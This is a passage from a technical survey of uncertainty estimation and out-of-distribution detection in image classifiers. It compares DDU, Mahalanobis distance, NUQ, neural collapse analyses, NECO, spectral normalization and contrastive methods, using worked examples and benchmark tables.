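Softmax entropy did about equally well in all three networks, because many pictures of clothing had the same entropy as blended digits. Feature density was almost perfect in the ResNet but worse than entropy in LeNet.

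This is strong evidence that the two scores measure different things, but the test conditions were favorable. Mukhoti and colleagues had removed blends on which an ensemble disagreed, to get rid of junk images. This also removed many images that were both ambiguous and unusual, which are the hardest to assign to one kind of uncertainty.

The three networks also differ in architecture, so a comparison using only Wide ResNets better isolates each part's contribution. The table gives AUROC with and without spectral normalization (SN). Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

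| Training data and OOD data | Entropy, no SN | Density, no SN | Entropy, SN | Density, SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.941 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.854 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.781 | 0.826 | 0.831 |

The density did better than the entropy in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet without spectral normalization. Adding spectral normalization raised the density's AUROC by 0.05 on that pair but made much less difference on the other three.

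Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the separation in active learning, where people repeatedly label the images a model is most uncertain about. They started with 20 labeled digits and a pool with 60 blends for every ordinary digit. A good method should avoid the blends, because more labels don't resolve their ambiguity. With DDU's density as the score, accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels. With softmax entropy, it never got much above 50%. SNGP, DUQ and the density of a VGG-16 also did much worse than DDU.

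### Mahalanobis distance and its relative version

Fitting Gaussians to a trained network's features was not new. Kimin Lee and co-authors had done so in 2018, using the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

M(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

In the Mahalanobis method, all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which accounts for the features' spread, whereas DDU fits a separate matrix for each class. The reported Mahalanobis results also relied on small perturbations of each input, features from several layers, and tuning on OOD examples. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the method needed these additions because nothing in its training discouraged feature collapse.

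A shared covariance matrix, however, can use more data and takes less memory. The Wide ResNet has 640 features, and CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 vectors has zero variance in at least 141 of the 640 directions, so it isn't invertible without a correction, such as adding a small constant to the diagonal. A shared matrix can use all 50,000 images. For a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, separate matrices for ImageNet's 1,000 classes contain about 4 billion entries, compared with 4 million for a shared one.

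Relative Mahalanobis distance fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to its center. This is meant to ignore variation unrelated to class. In the two-class example, the overall center is (0, 0), and the overall variance is 5 along the first feature and 1 along the second. The clear example of B gets 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The novel input at (2, 6) gets 36 − 36.8, which is also −0.8, because the subtraction removes the second feature's effect on the score. That helps if the second feature records the lighting in a photograph, but it is a serious mistake if that feature is the only sign of an unfamiliar disease.

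### Replacing the Gaussians with neighbors or flows

A single Gaussian may describe a class badly if its features form several clusters or a curved shape. Kotelevskii and colleagues avoid this assumption in nonparametric uncertainty quantification (NUQ). For a new feature vector z, their method takes a weighted vote among nearby training examples:

p̂(c) = (sum of k(z, zᵢ) over neighbors of class c) / (sum of k(z, zᵢ) over all neighbors)

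where k is a kernel, usually Gaussian. Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the largest p̂(c). Epistemic uncertainty is proportional to the standard error of the vote:

τ = √(C · s² / (N · q(z)))

Here C is a constant that depends on the kernel, N is the number of training examples, q(z) is the density of the features, and s² is the largest value of p̂(c)(1 − p̂(c)). If the density falls by a factor of 100 and the vote stays the same, τ rises by a factor of 10.

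If all the neighbors belong to one class, s² is zero, so the formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty however low the density is. This could easily happen at (2, 6) in the two-class example, where the nearest training points mostly belong to B. NUQ's good results suggest that such cases are rare in practice or that the software guards against them.

NUQ and DDU had almost identical AUROCs on CIFAR-100 against SVHN (0.897 and 0.896), which isn't surprising because NUQ, like DDU, used one Gaussian per class to estimate q(z) there. NUQ's AUROC fell to 0.844 when it used a Gaussian kernel instead. The kernel worked better on ImageNet. NUQ detected ImageNet-O, which contains classes outside ImageNet's list, with an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.741 for DDU. Kotelevskii and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's classes are too irregular for single Gaussians.

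Posterior Networks use one normalizing flow per class. A flow is an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution into a more complicated one while keeping its density easy to compute. Each class starts with a count of 1, and its density at z, multiplied by its number of training examples, is added as evidence. If z has 98 units of evidence for A and none for B, the counts are 99 and 1, so A gets 99%. Far from the data, both counts are 1, so each class gets 50%.

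The flows train together with the feature extractor. Postels and colleagues found that the flows needed 10 features or fewer, which hurt accuracy on harder tasks. In their tests, a Posterior Network classified 52.0% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 61.0% for an ordinary softmax network.

The methods differ in cost as well as in how they describe the data:

| Method | During training | After training | For each new input | OOD examples |
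|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | New output layer and loss, gradient penalty | Nothing | Distance to each centroid | Not needed |
| DDU | Softmax network with spectral normalization | Fit one Gaussian per class | Density and softmax entropy | Not needed |
| Mahalanobis (2018) | Ordinary softmax network | Fit Gaussians at several layers | Distances, plus a perturbation of the input | Used for tuning |
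| Relative Mahalanobis | Ordinary softmax network | Fit the class Gaussians and an overall one | Two distances | Not needed |
| NUQ | Softmax network, preferably with spectral normalization | Index the training features, tune the kernel width | Search for neighbors | Not needed |
| Posterior Networks | Flows and feature extractor together | Nothing | Density under each flow | Not needed |

NUQ has to keep the training features available, but the search is fast. On ImageNet, fitting took 28 minutes, compared with 49 hours for training the network, and scoring added about 9% to the running time.

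### A density score ignores the prediction

DDU's density depends on where an input's features lie, not on which class the network predicts. Swapping the labels A and B on the output layer of the two-class network would make nearly every prediction wrong but leave every density unchanged.

The density can therefore flag inputs that the network classifies correctly. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. NUQ, whose epistemic score also relies on density, separated them from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 0.995. That is excellent OOD detection, but rejecting all the renditions would also discard any that the network had classified correctly, such as a painting of a goldfish.

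The network can also misclassify inputs that have high density. The ambiguous input at (0, 0) has a density well above DDU's threshold, but any prediction there will be wrong half the time. On corrupted photographs, Postels and colleagues found that DDU's density separated correct predictions from incorrect ones less well than softmax entropy did.

DDU's entropy score is meant to catch ambiguous cases. But DDU has no rule for weighing entropy against density, so if a doctor has time to review only 50 photographs, someone must decide how to rank those with high entropy against those with low density.

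Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, combine the two. They rescale the log density so that the lowest value in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, clip values outside that range to 0 or 1, and multiply the logits by the result. Lower density therefore raises the softmax temperature, and a sufficiently novel input gets equal probabilities for all classes.

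However, the least typical training input also gets equal probabilities, even though its label is known. The scale is also sensitive to outliers. In the two-class example, the novel input at (2, 6) has a log density of about −20.5. If the lowest log density in the training set is −12, the multiplier is 0 and each class gets 50%. If a single training outlier has a log density of −40, the multiplier is 0.52 and the same input gets 98% for class B.

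## Does neural collapse help or hinder the detection of novel inputs?

Density and centroid scores depend on how tightly the training features of each class cluster, and long training makes the clusters much tighter. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named the end state neural collapse. They trained 480 networks, covering three architectures, seven image collections and a range of learning rates, and continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. Four changes occurred together:

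1. The features of each class converged on the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and spread out at the widest equal angles possible.
3. The output layer's weight vectors lined up with the class means.
4. The predicted class became the one with the nearest mean.

The angle follows from a short calculation. With K equally common classes, the centered means add up to zero. Scale them to length 1 and let c be the cosine between any two. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, which has to be zero, so

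c = −1/(K − 1)

With two classes, the class means point in opposite directions, and with three they are 120° apart. With ten, the angle between any two means is 96° (a cosine of −0.11), and with 100 the means are almost perpendicular. The K means span only K − 1 dimensions, which for CIFAR-10 is 9 of the Wide ResNet's 640 feature dimensions.

Researchers usually measure the first change with

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / K

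where Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and † marks a pseudoinverse. NC1 is zero when collapse is complete.

### Neural collapse is not the same as feature collapse

Neural collapse describes training inputs of the same class. The harmful kind of feature collapse concerns where novel inputs land. In the earlier problem with two inputs, where only the sign of x₁ matters, a network can have either one without the other:

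| Features | Neural collapse | Features of (1, 0) | Features of (1, 1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | No: 36% of the variance is within classes | 1 | 1 |
| sign(x₁), and the amount by which \|x₂\| exceeds 5 | Almost complete | (1, 0) | (1, 995) |

The features in the second row put nearly every training input at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), because x₂ almost never exceeds 5 in training, but they still keep the novel input far away.

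However, nothing in the training data favors that threshold at 5. The simplest fully collapsed network would output only sign(x₁) and would give (1, 1000) the same output as the positive examples. Similarly, a network that gives every truck identical features has to discard color and viewing angle, and it may also discard them when they are the only sign that an input is novel.

Collapse on the training images doesn't guarantee collapse even on new images of the same classes, as *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. So measurements on training data cannot show where the network maps novel inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues check this more directly by comparing the feature densities of novel and familiar inputs. Identical features have identical densities, so if the two sets of densities don't overlap,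 there is no feature collapse between novel and familiar inputs.

### Tight classes can make novel inputs stand out

A novel input whose features are 3 units from the nearest class mean is only mildly unusual if the class has a standard deviation of 1. If the class's standard deviation shrinks to 0.1 and the input's features stay where they are, they are 30 standard deviations from the mean.

*Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested whether faster collapse improves DDU, which fits one Gaussian per class. To speed up collapse, it used L2 normalization, which divides each feature vector by its length so that the output layer can use only the vector's direction. After 60 epochs, this lowered NC1 in a ResNet-18 from 2.69 to 0.17. The table gives averages over 15 runs on CIFAR-10, with the worst run in parentheses.

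| Network | Epochs | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 350 | 0.915 (0.877) | 0.875 (0.861) | 93.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 60 | 0.912 (0.848) | 0.824 (0.796) | 89.8% |
| ResNet-18, normalized | 60 | 0.938 (0.924) | 0.881 (0.878) | 92.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 350 | 0.955 (0.903) | 0.871 (0.817) | 93.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.944 (0.869) | 0.837 (0.794) | 91.6% |
| ResNet-50, normalized | 100 | 0.945 (0.927) | 0.894 (0.892) | 94.1% |

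The worst runs improve most consistently. But normalization also changes how the network trains, so the table doesn't show that collapse caused the improvement.

A second experiment isolates collapse better by training 15 ordinary networks further from epoch 50 in two ways, either with cross-entropy as before or with a loss made only of collapse measures. After two epochs, the AUROC against SVHN had risen by an average of 0.038 with the collapse loss and 0.008 with cross-entropy. Over 20 epochs, the average gain with cross-entropy never exceeded 0.017. But nearly all the networks trained with the collapse loss began to get worse after about five epochs.

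The same pattern appeared in ordinary training. Over 350 epochs, AUROC rose as the angles between the class means became more equal, with a correlation of −0.89 between AUROC and the remaining inequality. But between epochs 150 and 350, the two were uncorrelated.

Later papers cite these normalization results in support of opposite conclusions. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) takes them as evidence that collapse helps detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes collapse as harmful and normalization as a partial remedy.

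Another explanation for the benefits of normalization doesn't require collapse. Cross-entropy training pushes all feature vectors toward the same length, so length carries little information about the individual image. With normalization, the loss doesn't depend on length, so each gradient step is perpendicular to the feature vector and makes it slightly longer. (A step of 1 perpendicular to a vector of length 3 gives a length of 3.16.) Familiar kinds of image may therefore end up with longer vectors.

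Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, scored inputs only by the length of the feature vector before normalization. A ResNet-18 trained for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 0.974 against SVHN and 0.887 against CIFAR-100. Both are higher than the AUROCs in the table for the normalized ResNet-18's density scores, which can't use length. Haas and colleagues also say that their method doesn't require neural collapse.

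### NECO looks for novel inputs outside the class directions

Ten collapsed class means span only nine dimensions, so a novel input may be detectable from its features in the remaining dimensions. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average feature vector of CIFAR-100 and SVHN images. As training went on, this average became nearly perpendicular to the CIFAR-10 class means.

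Their score finds the few directions in which the training features vary most, projects a new feature vector h onto them with a matrix P, and computes

NECO = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

If the first two of three coordinates are the main directions, a familiar vector (3, 0, 0.3) scores 0.995 and a novel one (0.3, 0.4, 2) scores 0.24. For vision transformers, the score is also multiplied by the largest logit.

Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that if the features are collapsed and the average feature vector of the novel images is perpendicular to the class means, then that average scores zero. They acknowledge that this doesn't cover individual images. For example, two novel images with feature vectors (3, 0, 1) and (−3, 0, 1) average to (0, 0, 1), which scores zero, but each image scores 0.95.

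The ResNet-18 results compare NECO with three other scores. NuSA, an older method, measures how much of the feature vector lies in directions the output layer uses.

| Training data and OOD data | Softmax | Mahalanobis | NuSA | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.958 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.851 | 0.812 | 0.857 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
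| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.559 | 0.703 | 0.703 |

NECO clearly beats the softmax on the first and third pairs but loses to it on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. It performs almost the same as NuSA, which makes no use of collapse, so the theory of collapse helps explain the approach but does little to improve it.

### Collapse removes what a Gaussian needs

Mahalanobis distance did worse than the softmax on three of those four pairs, and collapse may be why. The distance uses the inverse of the within-class covariance, and collapse shrinks that covariance toward zero. When collapse is complete, only the small constant ε, added to the diagonal to keep the matrix invertible, remains. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then ‖z − μ‖²/ε, a rescaled squared Euclidean distance to the class mean that no longer accounts for how each class normally varies.

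Partial collapse can cause a different problem if test images from the known classes collapse less than training images. Suppose each feature has a standard deviation within a class of 0.1 on training images and 0.5 on test images. The squared distance per feature is then about 25 for a test image from a known class, compared with 1 for a training image. With many features, a threshold set on the training data would flag almost every test image from the known classes as novel. The AUROC might not show this, since it depends only on ranking.

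*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, an extra loss that makes classes compact by pulling features toward their class center, worsens OOD detection. In its experiments, combining L2 normalization with Mahalanobis distances from several layers worked better. Since L2 normalization also speeds up collapse, the result is evidence against explicitly forcing compactness, but not against every form of collapse.

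Training can also reduce the number of dimensions along which features vary more generally. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes an especially severe loss of dimensions in networks trained on a single domain. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that LogitNorm, which normalizes the logits during training to reduce overconfidence, left several feature directions with almost no variance. It also found that in a two-feature network trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN images gathered near the origin. This makes the SVHN images easy to detect if the familiar classes stay well away from the origin, but differences among the novel images largely disappear.

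### Better detection, worse transfer

Harun and colleagues measured collapse and detection at different layers of a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. More collapsed layers tended to be better at detecting novel images (a correlation of 0.77), but their features tended to be worse for classifying new categories (−0.60).

They then built a network with separate parts for detection and transfer. The encoder, which is most of the network, has a loss term that pushes neighboring feature vectors apart. It is followed by a two-layer projector whose weights are frozen in the symmetric pattern that collapsed class means form. For detection, they report the share of novel images the system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. For transfer, they train a new classifier on the features and report its error on the new categories. Both figures are averages over eight datasets, and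 lower is better.

| Features | NC1 | Novel images accepted | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG17 | 0.77 | 94.9% | 49.5% |
| Modified VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| Modified VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| Modified ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| Modified ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |

The projector detects more novel images than the encoder, but it still accepts 65% of them, which is a poor result. NC1 also doesn't predict detection reliably. The ordinary VGG17 was more collapsed than the modified encoder but accepted more novel images. A one-layer projector was slightly more collapsed than the two-layer one (NC1 of 0.375, compared with 0.393) but accepted 87.4% of novel images. In a small vision transformer, the modifications slightly weakened collapse, but the share of novel images accepted still fell from 90.2% to 83.2%.

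The trade-off makes sense because detection and transfer require different features. If a network maps every unfamiliar bird to one spot far from all the familiar classes, detection is perfect, but no classifier can use those features to tell the birds apart.

### Taking the uncertainty from an earlier layer

If the last layer has collapsed, an earlier one may still contain the information needed for a distance-based score. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) uses such a layer to add uncertainty estimates to a trained classifier without retraining its feature extractor.

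One method for detecting novel inputs chooses a layer by taking two measurements at every layer. The first is the within-class share of the total variance, tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_T). The method treats a layer as collapsed if this share is below 0.2, which means the variance between classes is more than four times the variance within them. The second is the accuracy of a classifier that picks the nearest class mean. The method uses the most accurate layer that hasn't collapsed, and sometimes combines the layers on either side of the cutoff.

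Early layers have many outputs. The chosen layer of a ResNet-50 has 131,072, so a full covariance matrix would have about 17 billion entries. The method therefore compresses the outputs, using separate covariance estimates for each channel, and then fits a new probabilistic model to the result. This model is one Gaussian per class for OOD detection, as in DDU, and a linear layer with a Laplace approximation for classification.

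In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed collapse until the final layer. Without it, collapse came earlier, but some layers before the collapse already classified about as well as the last one. Jimenez and Katzfuss saw something similar in a small network trained on the sign of x₁. Changing x₂ still changed the final features under a tight spectral limit, but with a looser limit, an earlier layer separated inputs that differed in x₂ and the next layer merged them.

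They repeated the Dirty-MNIST test, which trains on clear and ambiguous digits and uses clothing as the novel images:

| Network | AUROC, digits against clothing | AUROC, clear against ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, spectral normalization | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, earlier layer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, earlier layer | 1.00 | 0.95 |

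The ResNet-18 had almost no room for improvement on clothing. The VGG-16 result is more informative because that network has no residual connections and its final features mixed digits with clothing, although an earlier layer separated them.

On CIFAR-10, using an earlier layer of a Wide ResNet lowered the expected calibration error from 0.023 to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. Spectral normalization lowered the error only to 0.022. Some of the improvement from using an earlier layer may come from the new Bayesian output layer, since the comparison networks kept their ordinary output layers.

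The selection rule can also choose a layer with feature collapse. A layer that outputs only x₁ passes both tests, with a within-class share of 0.36 and nearly perfect nearest-mean accuracy. But it gives the same output for (1, 1000) as for (1, 0).

### What decides whether collapse helps

Detection depends on how far novel inputs lie from the class means relative to the spread of familiar test inputs, and collapse can reduce both. Suppose the distance starts at 3 and the spread at 1. If training reduces them to 1 and 0.2, the ratio rises from 3 to 5 and detection improves. If the spread still falls to 0.2 but the distance falls to 0.3, the ratio drops to 1.5 and detection gets worse.

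This could explain why training directly on collapse helped for a few epochs and then hurt, although *Inducing Early Neural Collapse* does not establish the mechanism. It could also explain why two of Harun and colleagues' projectors had very different detection rates despite having almost the same NC1. NC1 and the within-class share measure only the spread, and usually only on training images. Choosing a layer or a stopping point for detection also requires measuring where the network maps some novel inputs, and the choice may not work for other kinds of novel input.

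## Can a network preserve distances and still ignore irrelevant differences?

A network should flag the input (1, 1000) if x₂ is something like a medical measurement, but not if it is something like the temperature on a distant planet. We can't tell which it is from the training data alone. Without more information, van Amersfoort and colleagues find it natural to treat the input as a generative model would. Such a model estimates how probable each input is, so it would flag (1, 1000) whatever x₂ means.

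That default works poorly when many measurements are irrelevant. Suppose each input includes 100 independent irrelevant measurements, and each has a 1% chance of an unusual value. A detector that reacts to any unusual value would flag 63% of ordinary inputs. Raising the threshold until it flags only 1% of ordinary inputs also makes it less sensitive to the one measurement that matters.

A strictly bi-Lipschitz feature extractor can't ignore the planet's temperature, because its lower bound keeps (1, 0) and (1, 1000) apart, but the output layer can. If the features are (x₁, x₂) and the logits are 2x₁ and 0, the softmax gives the positive class a probability of 88% for both inputs. A density fitted to the same features drops almost to zero at (1, 1000), which causes a false alarm but leaves the correct prediction unchanged. A GP with an RBF kernel uses the same distances for its prediction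 and its variance, so an irrelevant difference also pulls the prediction back toward 50%.

### Pixel distance can rank images in the wrong order

A classifier generalizes well partly because it gives the same answer when irrelevant things change, such as the position of an object. Those changes are often large in pixel distance. For example, suppose white pixels are 1, black pixels are 0, and a "1" is a vertical stroke of ten white pixels on black. Shifting the stroke one pixel to the right changes 20 pixels, so the new image is √20, or about 4.47, from the original. Adding a four-pixel bar at the top turns the "1" into a "7", but the new image is only 2 from the original.

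The 7 can be farther from the original than the shifted 1 is in feature space only if L₂ is more than 2.24 times L₁. In a network of 12 residual blocks whose branches have Lipschitz constants of at most 0.01, L₂ is only 1.27 times L₁, so this ordering is impossible. With a limit of 0.1, L₂ is 11 times L₁, so the ordering is possible, although the bound doesn't encourage it.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues recommend building known invariances into the architecture, as convolutional networks do. When an object moves in the image, the convolution's output moves with it. Averaging that output over all positions at the end removes information about where the object is, apart from effects of image edges and reduced resolution. This is deliberate feature collapse, and it's safe only if position is never the only sign that an input is new.

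Too much invariance also causes errors. In two 2019 papers, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and co-authors described networks that fail to respond when the correct class changes, which they called excessive invariance. One of the papers concerns networks trained to withstand any small change in the pixels. In the stroke example, a network that gives the same answer to everything within a distance of 4.5 will tolerate the shift, but it will also classify the 7 as a 1. Liu and colleagues cite that paper in support of the lower Lipschitz bound.

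### Does preserving more distance give better uncertainty?

Spectral normalization did not improve SNGP on CIFAR-10, though it should have if these methods needed more distance preservation. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison after adding other techniques to the GP layer: dropout (switching off random units and averaging several passes), ensembling, and AugMix (training on mixtures of altered copies of each image). The table gives AUROC against SVHN without and with spectral normalization (SN).

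| Added to the GP layer | CIFAR-10, no SN | CIFAR-10, SN | CIFAR-100, no SN | CIFAR-100, SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| Dropout | 0.960 | 0.953 | 0.825 | 0.840 |
| Ensembling | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.828 | 0.838 |
| AugMix | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.855 | 0.870 |

Spectral normalization made detection slightly worse in all four CIFAR-10 comparisons and slightly better in all four CIFAR-100 comparisons. Most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but the consistency on CIFAR-100 suggests a small real benefit. With a softmax output layer, spectral normalization lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-100 in three of the four comparisons. That fits the theory, since preserved distances can help only if the output layer uses them.

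Bacterial DNA is a more favorable case. Liu and colleagues trained networks on ten classes of bacteria and used 60 classes discovered later as novel inputs. Spectral normalization raised the AUROC from 0.640 to 0.658 with a softmax layer and from 0.654 to 0.672 with a GP layer. It also raised accuracy, so there was no trade-off. Even the best of these results is weak, because the score would still rank a novel sequence and a familiar one in the wrong order about a third of the time.

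The effect of a constraint also depends on the novel inputs used to test it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on pictures of clothing with several strengths of gradient penalty. With the strongest penalty, DUQ was worse at detecting handwritten digits than with no penalty, but its AUROC for printed letters rose from 0.933 to 0.945, a gain within the variation between runs. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%.

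Postels and colleagues tested the effect of regularization strength more directly. They trained four methods on handwritten digits at a range of strengths, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. For each network, they measured how well the uncertainty score ranked right answers ahead of wrong ones, where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. The table shows how this measure correlated with regularization strength.

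| Method | What it regularizes | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | Spectral normalization | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | Reconstruction of the input | 0.76 | 0.96 |

For DUQ, a stronger penalty clearly correlated with a worse ranking. The DDU and SNGP results are harder to interpret because a smaller coefficient means stronger regularization in both, and Postels and colleagues don't specify whether the signs in their table account for this. If the correlations use the raw coefficient, stronger regularization correlated with worse rankings for SNGP and better ones for DDU. If they use regularization strength, the reverse is true. Either way, the correlations for SNGP and DDU have opposite signs, even though both methods use the same constraint.

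Postels and colleagues suggest that the cause is the constraint's reliance on Euclidean distance between pixels, which they consider meaningless for images. A simpler possibility for this experiment is that the feature extractor lacked residual connections, since they describe it as a plain network with three hidden layers of 100 units and mention none. Without residual connections, spectral normalization only sets an upper bound on how much the network can stretch distances, so strengthening it would do nothing to keep inputs apart. They report similar results for OOD detection, and the same doubt applies to those.

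### Residual connections may do most of the work

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, separated the two halves of the constraint. They trained each network without residual connections, with them, and with both residual connections and spectral normalization. They put either DUE or NatPN on top of the network. NatPN, a successor to Posterior Networks, estimates the density of the features with a normalizing flow.

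In a toy problem with two round clusters, the residual connections alone prevented feature collapse. Loosening the limit on spectral normalization made the third network behave like the second. Charpentier and colleagues therefore attribute most of the protection against collapse to the residual connections.

On real images, the full constraint sometimes improved OOD detection for networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. It brought no significant improvement on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a collection of tissue images that includes a shifted test set. It also tended to lower accuracy on shifted versions of the familiar data.

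Charpentier and colleagues made colored digits by giving each digit three color channels and setting one to zero. If the channels start out equal, this moves the image by 58% of its own length in pixel space without changing the digit's shape. A network that has to preserve this difference carries color into its features, where it can disturb the classification. But the colored digits also appear among the OOD inputs that the uncertainty score is supposed to flag. A network that ignored color completely would classify them well but detect them as OOD no better than chance.

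These results concern spectral normalization as people use it, with limits of 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN. Limits above 1 don't guarantee a lower bound, so the experiment doesn't show what a strictly bi-Lipschitz network would do. Removing the residual connections also makes a network harder to train, which could explain part of their apparent benefit on real images.

### Approximate preservation and semantic distance

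Liu and colleagues agree that strict preservation of distance is "both impossible and likely undesirable", so they loosen the limit c and choose it on held-out data, which consist of familiar inputs. In the two-feature problem, a network that keeps x₂ and one that drops it can be equally accurate on every held-out example. Tuning c this way therefore assumes that a limit suited to familiar inputs will also keep the important novel ones apart.

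They also argue that bounds on pixel distance give some protection to semantic distance, meaning distance in what the inputs mean. Suppose the semantic distance between two inputs is r times their surface distance. Dividing the original bounds by r gives

(L₁/r) × semantic distance ≤ feature distance ≤ (L₂/r) × semantic distance

Adding the word "not" to a sentence changes its meaning much more than its surface form. If r is 100, the bound only guarantees that the features are at least L₁/100 times as far apart as the meanings, so the guarantee is weakest where a missed difference would matter most. Shifting a photograph changes its pixels much more than its meaning, so r might be 0.01, and the features must then be at least 100 × L₁ times as far apart as the meanings.

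The argument fails if r is zero. Liu and colleagues allow two inputs to have a semantic distance of zero, but if those inputs differ on the surface, no finite upper factor exists. The planet's temperature is an example of this.

Data augmentation gives the network information about meaning that the bounds lack. A person chooses changes that shouldn't matter, such as a small rotation, and the network trains on altered copies with the original label. Adding AugMix to the GP layer without spectral normalization raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.902 to 0.927 and accuracy on corrupted photographs from 79.1% to 87.2%.

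Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that augmentation makes the features more distance aware. But a plain softmax network improved just as much, from 0.893 to 0.923, so AugMix may produce better features for any output layer. AugMix also made no difference for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where the AUROC stayed at 0.797. Liu and colleagues expect the strongest guarantee when test inputs lie close to the augmented training examples, and inputs from a novel disease may not.

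### Keeping features informative without a distance

Another group of methods gives the network a second task that it can't do if it throws too much away. In contrastive learning, the network receives two altered copies of each image and has to match them among the copies of other images. A common loss for one image is

−log [exp(s₊/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)]

where s₊ is the similarity between the features of the two copies, the sum runs over that pair and the pairs formed with other images, and T is a constant. Take a single other image, T = 0.5 and s₊ = 0.9. If the other image is equally similar, the loss is 0.69, and if its similarity is 0, the loss is 0.15. Merging different images is therefore costly even when they belong to the same class, which ordinary cross-entropy doesn't penalize at all.

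In contrastive learning, the alterations made to training images determine which differences the network learns to ignore. If they include changes of color, the network learns to ignore color and may miss a skin disease whose only sign is an unusual color. Contrastive learning relies on the assumption that differences irrelevant among familiar images are also irrelevant in novel ones. Postels and colleagues add that contrastive learning needs large batches and that people have to adapt the alterations to each task.

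MIR instead adds a decoder trained to reconstruct the input from the features. This needs no list of alterations, but the loss encourages the network to keep information only if it varies in the training data. If a measurement has a standard deviation of 0.01 in training, ignoring it adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error. Ignoring a corner that is black in every training image adds no error, even though a novel object might appear there.

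Charpentier and colleagues found that a reconstruction loss did not prevent collapse in their toy problem: the network still flattened two dimensions into one. The loss helped somewhat with handwritten digits but not with CIFAR images, whose reconstructions lost fine detail. These results are less encouraging than MIR's strong correlation in the rotation test, which also used digits.

Postels and colleagues compared MIR and a contrastive method, DCU, with SNGP on CIFAR-10. Like DDU, MIR and DCU fit one Gaussian per class to the features. The first three columns give AUROC for three sets of OOD images.

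| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.726 | 90.3% |
| MIR | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.752 | 88.9% |
| DCU | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.725 | 94.5% |

DCU is clearly best on SVHN and CIFAR-100. However, it was also trained for longer and with extensive augmentation, to which Postels and colleagues attribute its higher accuracy, so the contrastive loss may not fully explain its advantage. But on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, DCU's density was slightly worse than the entropy of an ordinary softmax at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.750 compared with 0.762.

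All three methods score poorly on STL-10, but nine of its ten classes are also in CIFAR-10, so most of its images show the same kinds of objects, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from a different collection. A perfect AUROC would require every STL-10 truck, including those the network classifies correctly, to get a higher uncertainty score than any CIFAR-10 image. That would be a bad result for someone who only wants to sort trucks from cats.

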